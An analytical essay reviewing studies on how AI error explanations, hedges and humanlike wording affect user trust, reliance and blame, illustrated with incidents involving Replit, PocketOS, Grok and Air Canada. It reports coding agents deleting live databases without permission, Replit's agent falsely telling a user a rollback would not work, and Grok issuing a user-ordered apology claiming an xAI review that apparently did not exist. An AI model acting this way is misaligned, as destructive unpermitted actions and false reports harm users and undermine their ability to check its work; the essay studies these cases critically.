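*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) tested whether useful explanations raise trust ratings by comparing messages that identified the fault with messages that didn't. The 54 participants each solved six puzzles with a robot arm. In three of the puzzles, the robot froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Participants' average trust rating was 6.66 out of 7 before any failures and 5.69 after the first.

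When the robot failed, it sometimes ignored the failure. Sometimes it said, "Something might have gone wrong with me", apologized, and asked the person to make any fixes. At other times it named the fault. If it had put a piece in the wrong place, it said, "I made a wrong decision and placed the object in the wrong location". If it had missed a piece, it said, "I didn't fully close my gripper, so I couldn't place the object". The first explanation is partly psychological, and the second describes a physical cause.

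When the robot misplaced or missed a piece, people trusted it significantly more if it said something than if it carried on as if nothing had happened. But specific explanations did not increase trust significantly more than the vague message "Something might have gone wrong with me". This comparison favoured the specific explanations, because the robot also corrected its error after giving one, but left the work to the human after the vague message. When the robot froze, its reaction made no clear difference to trust.

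With 54 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Participants could also see the puzzle, so they didn't need the robot to tell them that a triangle was in the wrong slot. A user whose agent has changed 200 files can't see the problem at a glance, and would have to spend hours checking if told only that "something might have gone wrong". That user might still report high trust on a questionnaire filled in straight afterwards, before finding the damage.

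### Repaired trust and deserved trust

An assistant deserves trust on a task to the extent that it does the task well and reports its failures honestly. Apologizing doesn't make it better at the task, so users may trust it more than it deserves after a message repairs their trust. Most of these experiments can't detect this because they count a higher trust rating as success.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats a person's trust in a delivery robot as either high or low and estimates how likely that trust is to change after each delivery. When the robot failed, a person with high trust had an estimated 0.88 probability of keeping it if the robot denied fault, 0.83 if it gave a short explanation, and 0.74 if it gave a long one. Although denial preserved trust best, the researchers advise against it when the robot really was to blame.

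Denials repaired trust least in the Michigan warehouse study, perhaps because participants could compare the serial numbers and see that the robot was wrong. If that is the reason, a false account repairs trust best when the user can't check it. For example, Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, and he couldn't tell that this was false until he tried one.

Among people who had already lost trust in the delivery robot, a successful delivery restored high trust with a probability of 0.21, compared with 0.10 for a long explanation and 0.04 for an apology with a promise. If the model is right, three successful deliveries in a row would restore high trust in about half of these people. Promises may even do harm, since Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

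People can also trust a system too little, so withholding explanations isn't the answer. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance, which is good when the aid is reliable, but it did so even when the trust was unwarranted.

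Drew's self-correction shows how this can happen. One participant said it meant that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". Sen and Lee had planned both the false statement and the correction, and Drew had learned nothing. The participant's conclusion would have been reasonable if Drew were a person, but Drew was a program. An assistant that says "I should have checked, and I'll be more careful" encourages users to draw the same conclusion, even if it will not change.

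A developer could give the same apology to users of two versions of an agent, one with the fault fixed and one without. If trust recovers equally in both groups, the apology is restoring it whether or not the fault has been fixed. The developer could then try a message that names the change and where to find it, such as "I can no longer delete files without your approval, and you can see this under permissions". Users of the unfixed version who looked there would find that nothing had changed.

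## Whether humanlike wording makes users rely on wrong answers

Critics of psychological wording worry that users will trust an assistant that sounds like a person the way they trust other people, and will then stop checking its work. Researchers call acting on a wrong answer overreliance, and rejecting a right one underreliance. To measure overreliance, an experiment has to include wrong answers and record what people do with them. Many experiments on humanlike language only ask people for ratings, which don't show whether someone who likes an assistant's apology will accept its next wrong answer.

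The ideal experiment would give people a psychological or a mechanistic explanation of the same error, then count how often they checked the assistant's later work. The studies below varied other things, such as a pronoun, a voice or a product description, so they provide only indirect evidence about explanations of mistakes.

### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest test. It examined whether people catch more errors when an AI system expresses doubt, and whether first-person wording makes a difference. 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, chosen so that most people wouldn't know the answers and a search engine wouldn't give them directly. Three of the four groups also saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search engine whose answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of its eight answers were wrong.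 Participants could consult any other source.

One of these three groups saw answers that expressed no doubt. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". The first-person hedges included "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the impersonal ones included "It's unclear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer was the same for all three groups.

| | No AI answers | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
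|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Participant's answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| How humanlike the system seemed (1 to 5) | – | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.13 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges changed both in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. People who saw no AI answers were the most accurate, because those who saw the AI's answers tended to follow them, and half were wrong.

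The improvement came from the questions that the AI got wrong. On those, people without the AI were right 64.7% of the time, but people who saw its answers without hedges were right only 33.0% of the time. Hedging the wrong answers reversed much of this loss, raising accuracy to 52.0% with first-person hedges and 48.0% with impersonal ones. But hedges also lowered accuracy on the questions that the AI got right, from 92.2% to 89.2% with a first-person hedge and from 94.8% to 83.1% with an impersonal one.

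People in the first-person group also reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the hedged answers, compared with 23.0% of the unhedged ones. This is the study's closest measure of whether people checked the answers, but it is self-reported.

### Did "I" make the difference?

When Kim and colleagues directly compared first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") with impersonal ones ("It's unclear"), the only significant difference was that people wanted to use the system less after first-person hedges. The differences in agreement and accuracy could be due to chance, so the results don't establish that only first-person hedges work.

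Still, "I'm not sure" may have made people warier of everything the system told them, while "It's unclear" may have warned them only about the hedged answer. On wrong answers without a hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group, which did about as well as people who never saw a hedge. People's explanations also fit this idea. Asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned its limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the idea needs to be tested separately.

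If this result holds, a user who reads "I guessed" might check the rest of the agent's work, while one who reads "the folder's label was ambiguous" might check only the label. General suspicion is useful with a system that is wrong half the time, like the one in this experiment, but it could lead people to reject good work from an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

The result also counts against the simple claim that psychological wording makes people rely on wrong answers, because "I'm not sure" and "I would guess" are psychological phrases and they helped. People didn't find the system more humanlike when it used them, so the benefit probably didn't come from seeing it as a person. More likely, any expression of doubt gives people a reason to check, whether or not the wording is psychological.

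*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) supports this explanation. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 4% of those that began "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's". They relied on 92% of answers that began "I'm entirely sure it's" and 92% of those that began "With high degree of confidence it's". In these pairs, reliance changed greatly with the confidence expressed but not with the use of the first person. However, all the percentages are multiples of four, as they would be with 25 responses per phrase, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the first person.

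Other evidence suggests that the pronoun can matter. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI called ShapeBot began its advice with either "I think" or "ShapeBot thinks". The experiment also compared "thinks" with "knows", and both changes affected how much people relied on ShapeBot. Kim and colleagues warn that the first person might strengthen confident statements as well as doubtful ones, even when the confidence isn't justified. After a mistake, an agent often makes both kinds of statement together. For example, "I guessed, but I've now checked everything" expresses doubt about the earlier work and confidence in the new work. The claim to have checked everything might reassure a user who should have been made cautious by the admission of guessing.

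### The pronoun and the voice

Cooperman's proposal to stop assistants from using "I" would do little good if the pronoun barely affects people's judgement. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,165 adults in the United States. Each person asked a simulated chatbot 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Its answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and about half of the participants also heard a computer-generated voice read the answers aloud.

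Using "I" had no overall effect on how humanlike or trustworthy the system seemed, how accurate or risky people thought its information was, or whether they said they would check it elsewhere. But it did make information about medication seem more accurate and less risky, and it had the opposite effect for information about careers. One possible reason is that a system that says "I" sounds like an expert on medication but like someone giving an opinion on careers.

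The voice had a clearer effect. It made the system seem slightly more humanlike, by less than one point on a 25-point scale, and people rated the same information as more accurate when they heard it. But the voice didn't change how trustworthy people rated the system overall, and had no general effect on whether they said they would check the answers.

In a follow-up study, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared 1,530 people from four generations. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, rated the system as less humanlike and its answers as less accurate. According to Google Research, the voice again raised both ratings, and using "I" again had no overall effect.

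These studies provide little evidence about "I panicked". "I found" is about as mild as first-person wording gets, since people also say that a search engine finds things. Participants in the 2024 study may also have stopped noticing an opening they saw 20 times. The results weaken the case for removing only the pronoun, although Cohn and colleagues still advise developers to consider alternatives to "I" because of the result for medication.

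Asking people whether they would check an answer is also a poor way to find out whether they do. In the medical experiment, people said they had based their answers on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but they had clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the link titles, as one participant described doing.

### Seeming human and seeming reliable

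Humanlike wording might cause overreliance by making the system seem human, which leads people to trust it and so check its answers less. But what makes a chatbot seem human can differ from what makes people trust it. In Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, 115 people, mostly young adults, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot that ran on Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show low, medium or high levels of warmth and competence. For the others, they varied its cognitive empathy (recognizing what someone feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling).

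Raising warmth from low to high made the chatbot seem 1.3 points more humanlike on a seven-point scale but raised trust by only 0.6 points. Raising competence increased trust by 2.3 points and had no significant effect on how humanlike the chatbot seemed. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more humanlike but did not increase trust. Cognitive empathy increased both, raising trust by about half a point.

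These ratings don't show whether people would have missed an error, but they do suggest that people could trust an explanation more because it sounds competent. Mechanistic wording may sound more competent than psychological wording. For example, "Compaction removed the instruction before the write operation" sounds more expert than "I forgot", so a user might trust the agent more after reading it, even if the agent had made it up. Kadambi and colleagues didn't test technical vocabulary, but this possibility is a reason not to assume that mechanistic wording is the cautious choice.

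How much people trust a model's advice also seems to depend on what they believe about its mind. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes attributing intelligence to a model, such as reasoning and planning, from attributing experience, such as emotions and consciousness. According to a summary by Educators Technology (2026), people who saw AI as intelligent took more of its advice, while those who saw it as emotional trusted it less on factual tasks. *The Embodied Hijack*, a paper on how people respond to AI, also reports that the two kinds of belief predicted trust in the model's advice differently.

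A link between beliefs and advice-taking doesn't show that changing the wording would change either one. People who think a model is intelligent may have had good answers from it before, which could explain both the belief and the trust. But if wording did change them, it would complicate Joanne Jang's preference for thinking words over feeling words. People might keep taking the assistant's advice after "I misremembered," which presents it as an intelligent being that made a mistake, but become more careful with its facts after "I panicked," which presents it as emotional.

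### When other people describe the AI

Some experiments vary how a company or a narrator describes AI but don't vary the system's own words. They are more directly relevant to Simon Willison's warning that ChatGPT will "lie" than to an agent's account of its own mistakes.

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 954 people compared eight pairs of fictional products, such as two legal advisers or two personal assistants. One product in each pair was described in humanlike language and the other in plain language. The humanlike descriptions used four kinds of language: words for thinking, such as "know" or "believe"; words that presented the product as an independent agent; biological metaphors, such as "neurons"; and words for communicating. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, people chose the humanlike description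 2,544 times (51%) and the plain one 2,441 times (49%), a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

The type of product seemed to matter more. People did favour humanlike descriptions of personal assistants, and did so again in a second study that used a different kind of humanlike language for the same products. The overall result is hard to interpret because participants had to choose one product, and some said they distrusted both and picked the one that could do less harm. Participants also never used the products, so the study couldn't show whether a humanlike description makes people miss mistakes.

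*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured both trust and behaviour. In the first study, 470 people watched either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. These followed Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances respectively. The companion video led people to attribute more thinking and feeling to language models, but the tool video produced the highest reported trust in the models' outputs, at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for the companion video. If people trusted a model more because they saw it as having a mind, we would expect the companion video to produce more trust than the tool video.

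In a second study nine months later, 604 new participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one answer began with the claim that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but later included the claim that diving there was completely banned.

| Video | Participant's answer matched Theta's |
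|---|---|
| Companion | 76.6% |
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |

These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Trust was higher after the tool video in the first study, but there was no clear matching difference in people's behavior in the second. However, people who had watched the machine video agreed with 87.3% of Theta's consistent answers but only 57.1% of its self-contradictory ones, a significantly larger drop than among people who had watched no video.

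This is the best evidence here that a mechanistic picture of AI makes people more alert, but it has limits as evidence about error explanations. A video of several minutes can teach much more than one sentence from an agent. Half of the self-contradictory answers were correct, so rejecting them didn't necessarily make people more accurate. The video also didn't seem to protect people from wrong answers that were consistent. Replit's agent, for example, could make its false claim about the rollback without contradicting itself.

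Shorter texts may have less effect on what people believe. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people a news story that used either humanlike or computational metaphors. The choice of metaphor had no effect on the mental capacities they attributed to language models. An agent's explanation of an error is usually shorter than a news story, but people may read it more closely when it concerns their own files.

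### Nineteen kinds of humanlike language

These studies use "humanlike" for very different things. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to tell them apart by identifying 19 types of expression that can make an AI system seem human. The researchers drew these types from earlier research and from 395 pieces of text produced by AI systems. They collected the texts from 50 sources, such as news articles and social media posts, in which someone had described a system as humanlike or harmful.

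An explanation of a mistake can easily contain several kinds of humanlike expression. In this scheme, remembering expresses intelligence, and "forgot" presumably does too. Admitting an error or expressing doubt is self-assessment, and "I" falls under self-awareness and identity. "Panicked" would express emotion. An apology can express morality, because it suggests that the system can answer for what it did, and a promise to be more accurate expresses an intention.

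The taxonomy of humanlike expressions includes plain wording. One example of self-assessment is "My previous response was an error on my part", which is close to a record-based report. Even "I'm just a language model!" can make a system seem more human, since it suggests that the system can compare itself with other things. A developer can therefore reduce the number of humanlike features in an explanation, but probably can't remove them all. The taxonomy doesn't measure how strongly each type of expression affects people, or whether the effect is harmful. DeVrio and colleagues note that expressions of uncertainty might make a system seem more human and still help people avoid relying on it too much.

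The table applies their categories to the studies above. The matches are approximate, because the researchers had other purposes in mind.

| Study | What varied | Closest type of expression | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | First-person, impersonal or no hedges | Self-assessment, with or without "I" | Agreement with the AI, accuracy, ratings |
| *Relying on the Unreliable* | Degree of confidence | Self-assessment | Reliance on the answer |
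| Cohn and colleagues | "I" or "the system", and a voice | Self-awareness and identity; the list covers text, not voices | Ratings, stated intention to check |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth, competence and empathy | Agreeableness and emotions; competence has no close match | Ratings |
| Colombatto and colleagues | People's beliefs about the model's mind | None, because these are beliefs and not wording | Advice-taking |
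| Inie and colleagues | Product descriptions | None, because someone else describes the system | Choice between two products |
| Chen and colleagues | Videos about language models | None, because someone else describes the system | Ratings, then agreement with the AI |

This explains many of the apparent conflicts between the experiments. A spoken voice can raise accuracy ratings while "I" doesn't, because people hear the voice throughout the answer but see the pronoun only once, at the start. Warmth can raise trust while first-person doubt makes people less keen to use a system, because the doubt acts as a warning. None of these experiments can confirm or refute a claim as broad as "humanlike wording increases trust."

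The choice of which outcome to measure matters just as much. Of the three groups that saw AI answers, people shown first-person hedges were the most accurate but least wanted to use the system. A developer who only asked users whether they wanted to keep using the product would probably have dropped the version that made users most accurate. The medical experiment and the Theta study are the most useful for studying reliance on wrong answers, because both included wrong answers and recorded whether people followed them.

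### The missing direct test

None of these experiments had an assistant make an error and explain it in psychological terms to some people and in mechanistic terms to others. Konopka and Wiesche's comparison of apologies with technical replies came closer, but it measured whether people kept using the assistant, not whether they checked its work.

A direct test is easy to imagine. People ask an agent to sort a folder of invoices and tell it to leave one customer's files alone. The session grows long, compaction removes that instruction, and the agent moves twelve of the customer's files. It then gives each person one of three explanations:

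- Psychological: "I moved 12 of that customer's files. I forgot your instruction to leave them alone."
- Mechanistic: "I moved 12 of that customer's files. Your instruction to leave them alone was no longer in my context window."
- Record-based: "I moved 12 of that customer's files. You had told me to leave them alone."

Next, the agent sorts a second folder and gives a partly false report of what it did. The software records who opens the files, repeats the instruction or finds the errors. The report also has to contain plenty of correct work. Otherwise, a wording that made people distrust everything would look like a success.

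Testing "I panicked" would be harder than testing "I forgot." "I forgot" and "no longer in my context window" can describe the same event, but "I panicked" has no agreed mechanistic equivalent. Comparing it with the sentence about the context window would change the stated cause as well as the wording. Researchers could compare it with a statement that gives no cause. That would show whether mentioning panic affects how much users check answers, but not whether a mechanistic account of the same cause would work better.

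The study would need to be large. The medical experiment had just over 90 people in each of its two hedge groups, too few to establish that their accuracies of 72.8% and 67.9% really differed, and the gap between "I forgot" and its mechanistic equivalent could well be smaller. The researchers should also ask participants whether they know what a context window is. Participants who know might move the instruction to a place where compaction can't remove it, but those who don't might learn less from the mechanistic wording than from "I forgot".

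A company with a widely used agent could run this test without staging an error. Whenever the company found in its logs that compaction had removed a user's instruction, it could choose among the three explanations at random and count how many users opened the changed files. All three would be true, so the company wouldn't have to mislead anyone.

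## Who is blamed when the assistant says "I"

An assistant can't compensate anyone for a database it has deleted, but critics of psychological wording worry that "I panicked" or "I lied" makes it look like the culprit, so that people ask less of the company that built it or the person who put it to work. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues this about the word "hallucinate". One of its three reasons for saying "bullshit" instead is that attributing agency to a program may shift blame away from its programmers or users. People need to know who is responsible when something goes wrong, especially in health care. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that causes an accident. People may talk about the car's poor judgment, when the responsibility lies with the developers, the company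 or the operators.

The Scientific American article claims only that blame may shift, and its own example suggests otherwise. In 2023 a lawyer put citations invented by ChatGPT into a legal brief, and the lawyer got into trouble, even though such inventions are usually called "hallucinations". It's also unclear how "bullshit" would help, since "ChatGPT bullshitted" leaves out the lawyer and OpenAI just as "ChatGPT hallucinated" does.

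### The apology that a user ordered

On December 28, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a sexualized image of two young girls on X at a user's request. Within days, news outlets reported Grok's response as if the chatbot were a company spokesman. Reuters, for example, published *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026), and Newsweek wrote in its headline that Grok "Apologizes".

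Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reports that Grok wrote the apology after a user told it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The note expressed deep regret, called the incident "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. When asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote a note that dismissed the image as "just pixels" and told critics to log off. Other users had the apology rewritten in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a Star Wars character. The apology is therefore no better evidence of xAI's position than the defiant note.

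The claim about a review may have been the most misleading part of the apology, and it contains no psychological word. A reader could dismiss a chatbot's regret and still believe that engineers were working on the problem. Another Grok post made a similar claim in the company's voice: "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) checked the feeds of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Musk, and found no official acknowledgement of the issue. Days later, Grok took less than five minutes to publish at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or partly undressed, according to a Wired review that Techdirt cites.

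*Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, objects that headlines about Grok apologizing let the chatbot take the blame while Musk and other executives escape scrutiny. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". The essay argues that this reply should have been the headline because it was the company's only statement.

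That is good advice for journalists, but there is little evidence that the headlines protected xAI. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reports that by January 6, British and Indian officials had demanded action from X, French prosecutors had widened an investigation of the company, and the European Commission had called the images illegal. India also ordered X to review Grok's "technical and governance framework". These officials evidently knew whom to hold responsible. Ordinary readers may have been easier to mislead, but nobody seems to have measured that.

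### Blaming the user instead

When X did respond, on January 3, it blamed users. Its safety team announced that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) notes that the statement didn't apologize for how Grok worked. Later that month, in a comment quoted in TechRadar's *It will refuse to produce anything illegal*, Musk wrote that Grok generates images "only according to user requests".

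In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this is thought to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over what the company's own system produced. At the time, xAI was also defending a case in London about whether the developer is responsible for what users make.

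Musk's comment describes Grok as a tool that does what its users ask, which is close to how critics of anthropomorphism want people to see it. Yet the comment moves responsibility away from the company. Calling a chatbot a tool doesn't settle whether the fault lies with whoever used it or whoever made it.

Virginia and Oregon blamed the makers in lawsuits filed in November 2026. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that Virginia alleges the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". The AI company replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. If Virginia is right, the phrase in Grok's apology that helped xAI most was "a failure in safeguards", because it makes a business decision sound like an accident.

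### Who answered for Replit and PocketOS

Although Replit's agent said it had panicked, the company was still part of the discussion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the agent's behaviour "unacceptable". Tom's Hardware reports that he also said Replit had started to separate development databases from live ones automatically, was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code, and would improve backups and rollbacks.

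None of these changes depends on whether the agent panicked. Jason Lemkin's reactions also suggest that after such a failure, a customer values fixes more than an apology from the agent. The day before he discovered the deletion, he had asked the agent for an apology email about earlier problems, and he thought the email contained lies or half-truths. He replied to Masad's list of changes with "Mega improvements - love it!"

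The PocketOS agent accepted all the blame. It wrote that Jer Crane had never asked it to delete anything and that it had decided to do so on its own. Crane published this, but Farrant reports that he insisted the story wasn't about "one bad agent or one bad API". He blamed "systemic failures" in AI infrastructure and an industry that was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making those connections safe.

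"Systemic failures" is less useful than Masad's list because nobody can ask an industry to change a setting. But Crane was a customer and couldn't redesign the companies' products. The agent's confession was also convenient for him. It stated that he hadn't requested the deletion, which seems to be true, but it didn't address why a key that could delete live data was in a file the agent could read. A reader commenting on the Replit story joked that developers could now say, "It's not my fault! AI did it!"

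In both cases, people blamed the companies despite the agent's confession. But Lemkin and Crane had both been using coding agents in their work, so they may have been harder to distract than most customers.

### How people divide the blame

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested whether descriptions of an AI change how people assign responsibility. They took their subject from a portrait that Christie's advertised as the work of an algorithm and sold for $432,500 in 2018. In their first study, people read about a picture made with AI and rated how responsible each party was for the outcome. Those who saw the AI as more humanlike than the median gave the AI an average responsibility rating of 4.75, and the rest gave it 3.03.

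That was only a correlation, so in a second study, with about 320 people, the researchers varied how they described the AI. Some participants read about a tool that a human artist used, and others read about an AI artist that acted for itself. In the table, a t value above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Party | Part in making the picture | Responsibility when the AI was described as an agent |
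|---|---|---|
| AI system | Generated the picture | Higher (t = 2.59) |
| Artist | Trained the system, using the algorithm and existing pictures | Lower (t = −3.38) |
| Technologist | Created the learning algorithm | Higher (t = 3.16) |
| Curator | Chose the picture and took it to auction | No clear change |
| Crowd | Made the pictures that the system learned from | No clear change |

Participants also divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans. Describing the AI as an agent again reduced the artist's share and increased the technologist's.

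Someone like Crane, who puts an agent to work, most closely matches the artist, and a company like Anthropic, which builds the model, most closely matches the technologist. If the result carries over, "the agent decided to delete it" would move some blame from Crane to both the agent and Anthropic. That supports the concern about users in the Scientific American article but contradicts the one about programmers.

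The study only loosely matches the case of an assistant explaining its own mistake, since the artist in the story also trained the system. The version that described the AI as an agent changed what the AI did as well as the words used to describe it, so Epstein and colleagues can't say which change mattered. The story also had a narrator describe the AI, whereas an assistant that says "I panicked" is describing itself.

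People can also blame software and still hold humans responsible. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that whether people blamed an AI system depended most on whether they thought machines could be blamed at all. Those who thought so blamed the system about as much as they blamed its developer and its user. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked people about chatbots' apologies, some distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company.

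Blame that people assign to software still has to end up somewhere if there are damages to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studied this with mock jurors, who first divided the fault among an AI system, the company that deployed it, the user and the victim, and then did so again without the AI. One juror's answers came out roughly like this:

| | AI system | Company | User | Victim |
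|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 15% | 40% | 35% | 10% |
| Second division | – | 47% | 41% | 12% |

The juror kept the proportions almost the same, reasoning that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". But anyone who thinks the company should answer for its own AI would have given the company 55%. More than half of the AI's share went to the user and the victim. If the damages were $100,000 and the victim's share of the fault reduced the payment, the victim would get $88,000 instead of $90,000.

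One juror can't show how common this is. But if "I panicked" leads people to put some of the fault on the agent, the company that deployed it may not be the one to pay for that share.

### An airline and its chatbot

A Canadian tribunal has considered whether a company can treat its chatbot as a separate party. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a lawyer's commentary on the case (Sookman, 2024), describes how Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply after his flight for a reduced bereavement fare. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this. Moffatt asked for the difference in price, and Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

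The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded $650.88, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

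The tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on how the chatbot worded its answer. If the chatbot had later written "I lied to you about the fare", Air Canada would presumably have owed the same amount. An American appeals court applied the same principle in 1972, when it held an insurance company to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. The court remarked that if a computer doesn't think like a man, "it is man's fault".

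Moffatt's case was easy, however. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the airline couldn't argue that it had tested the chatbot carefully. It also doesn't seem to have relied on any disclaimer. Sookman adds that the chatbot reportedly didn't use AI. He expects later cases to examine which of several companies is responsible for an AI system's output. A dispute over PocketOS might involve Cursor, Anthropic and Railway as well as Crane's own company.

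### Sentences that leave everyone out

Defenders of "I" can reply that the pronoun shows which part of a system failed and doesn't excuse anyone else. A nurse who says "I gave the wrong dose" hasn't cleared the hospital of blame, since it may have stored two similar bottles side by side.

Mechanistic wording can hide responsibility just as well, because it lets writers easily describe a failure without mentioning any person or company. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, xAI apologized as "we". But it gave the cause as "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", as quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*. That may well be accurate, but it leaves out who wrote and approved the update. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* called the explanation "a flimsy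 excuse".

The sentences below are illustrations based on the PocketOS deletion. They assume, as Crane reported, that nothing asked for confirmation before the data disappeared.

| Sentence | Component | Setting that allowed it | Who can change the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An error occurred and the data was lost." | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| "A credential mismatch triggered a volume deletion." | The credential, which is misleading | Not named | Not named |
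| "I panicked and deleted your data." | The agent | Not named | Not named |
| "I sent the delete command, using a key from an unrelated file." | The agent | A key within the agent's reach | Not named |
| "I sent the delete command, using a key from an unrelated file. Railway ran it without asking for confirmation. You can revoke the key, and Railway can add a confirmation step." | The agent | The key and the missing confirmation | PocketOS and Railway |

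The second sentence is mechanistic and the third is psychological, but the third is better on this point because it at least names the agent. The last sentence is the most useful, and Crane could check each part of it. It does not settle who should pay, which depends on contracts the agent may never have seen.

The assistant's wording matters when the user is partly responsible for the problem. Harland and colleagues found that people reacted badly when an AI's apology shifted responsibility to them. If the assistant told Crane "You left the key where I could find it", that might be true, but it would sound like an excuse. It could instead say "You can revoke the key", so that Crane knows what to do.

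An assistant also shouldn't describe what its developer is doing unless it has that information. Grok could have responded to the request for an apology with "I don't know whether xAI is reviewing this". A commitment to change the product has to come from someone with the authority to make it, as Masad's did. Customers can then check whether the company has kept it.
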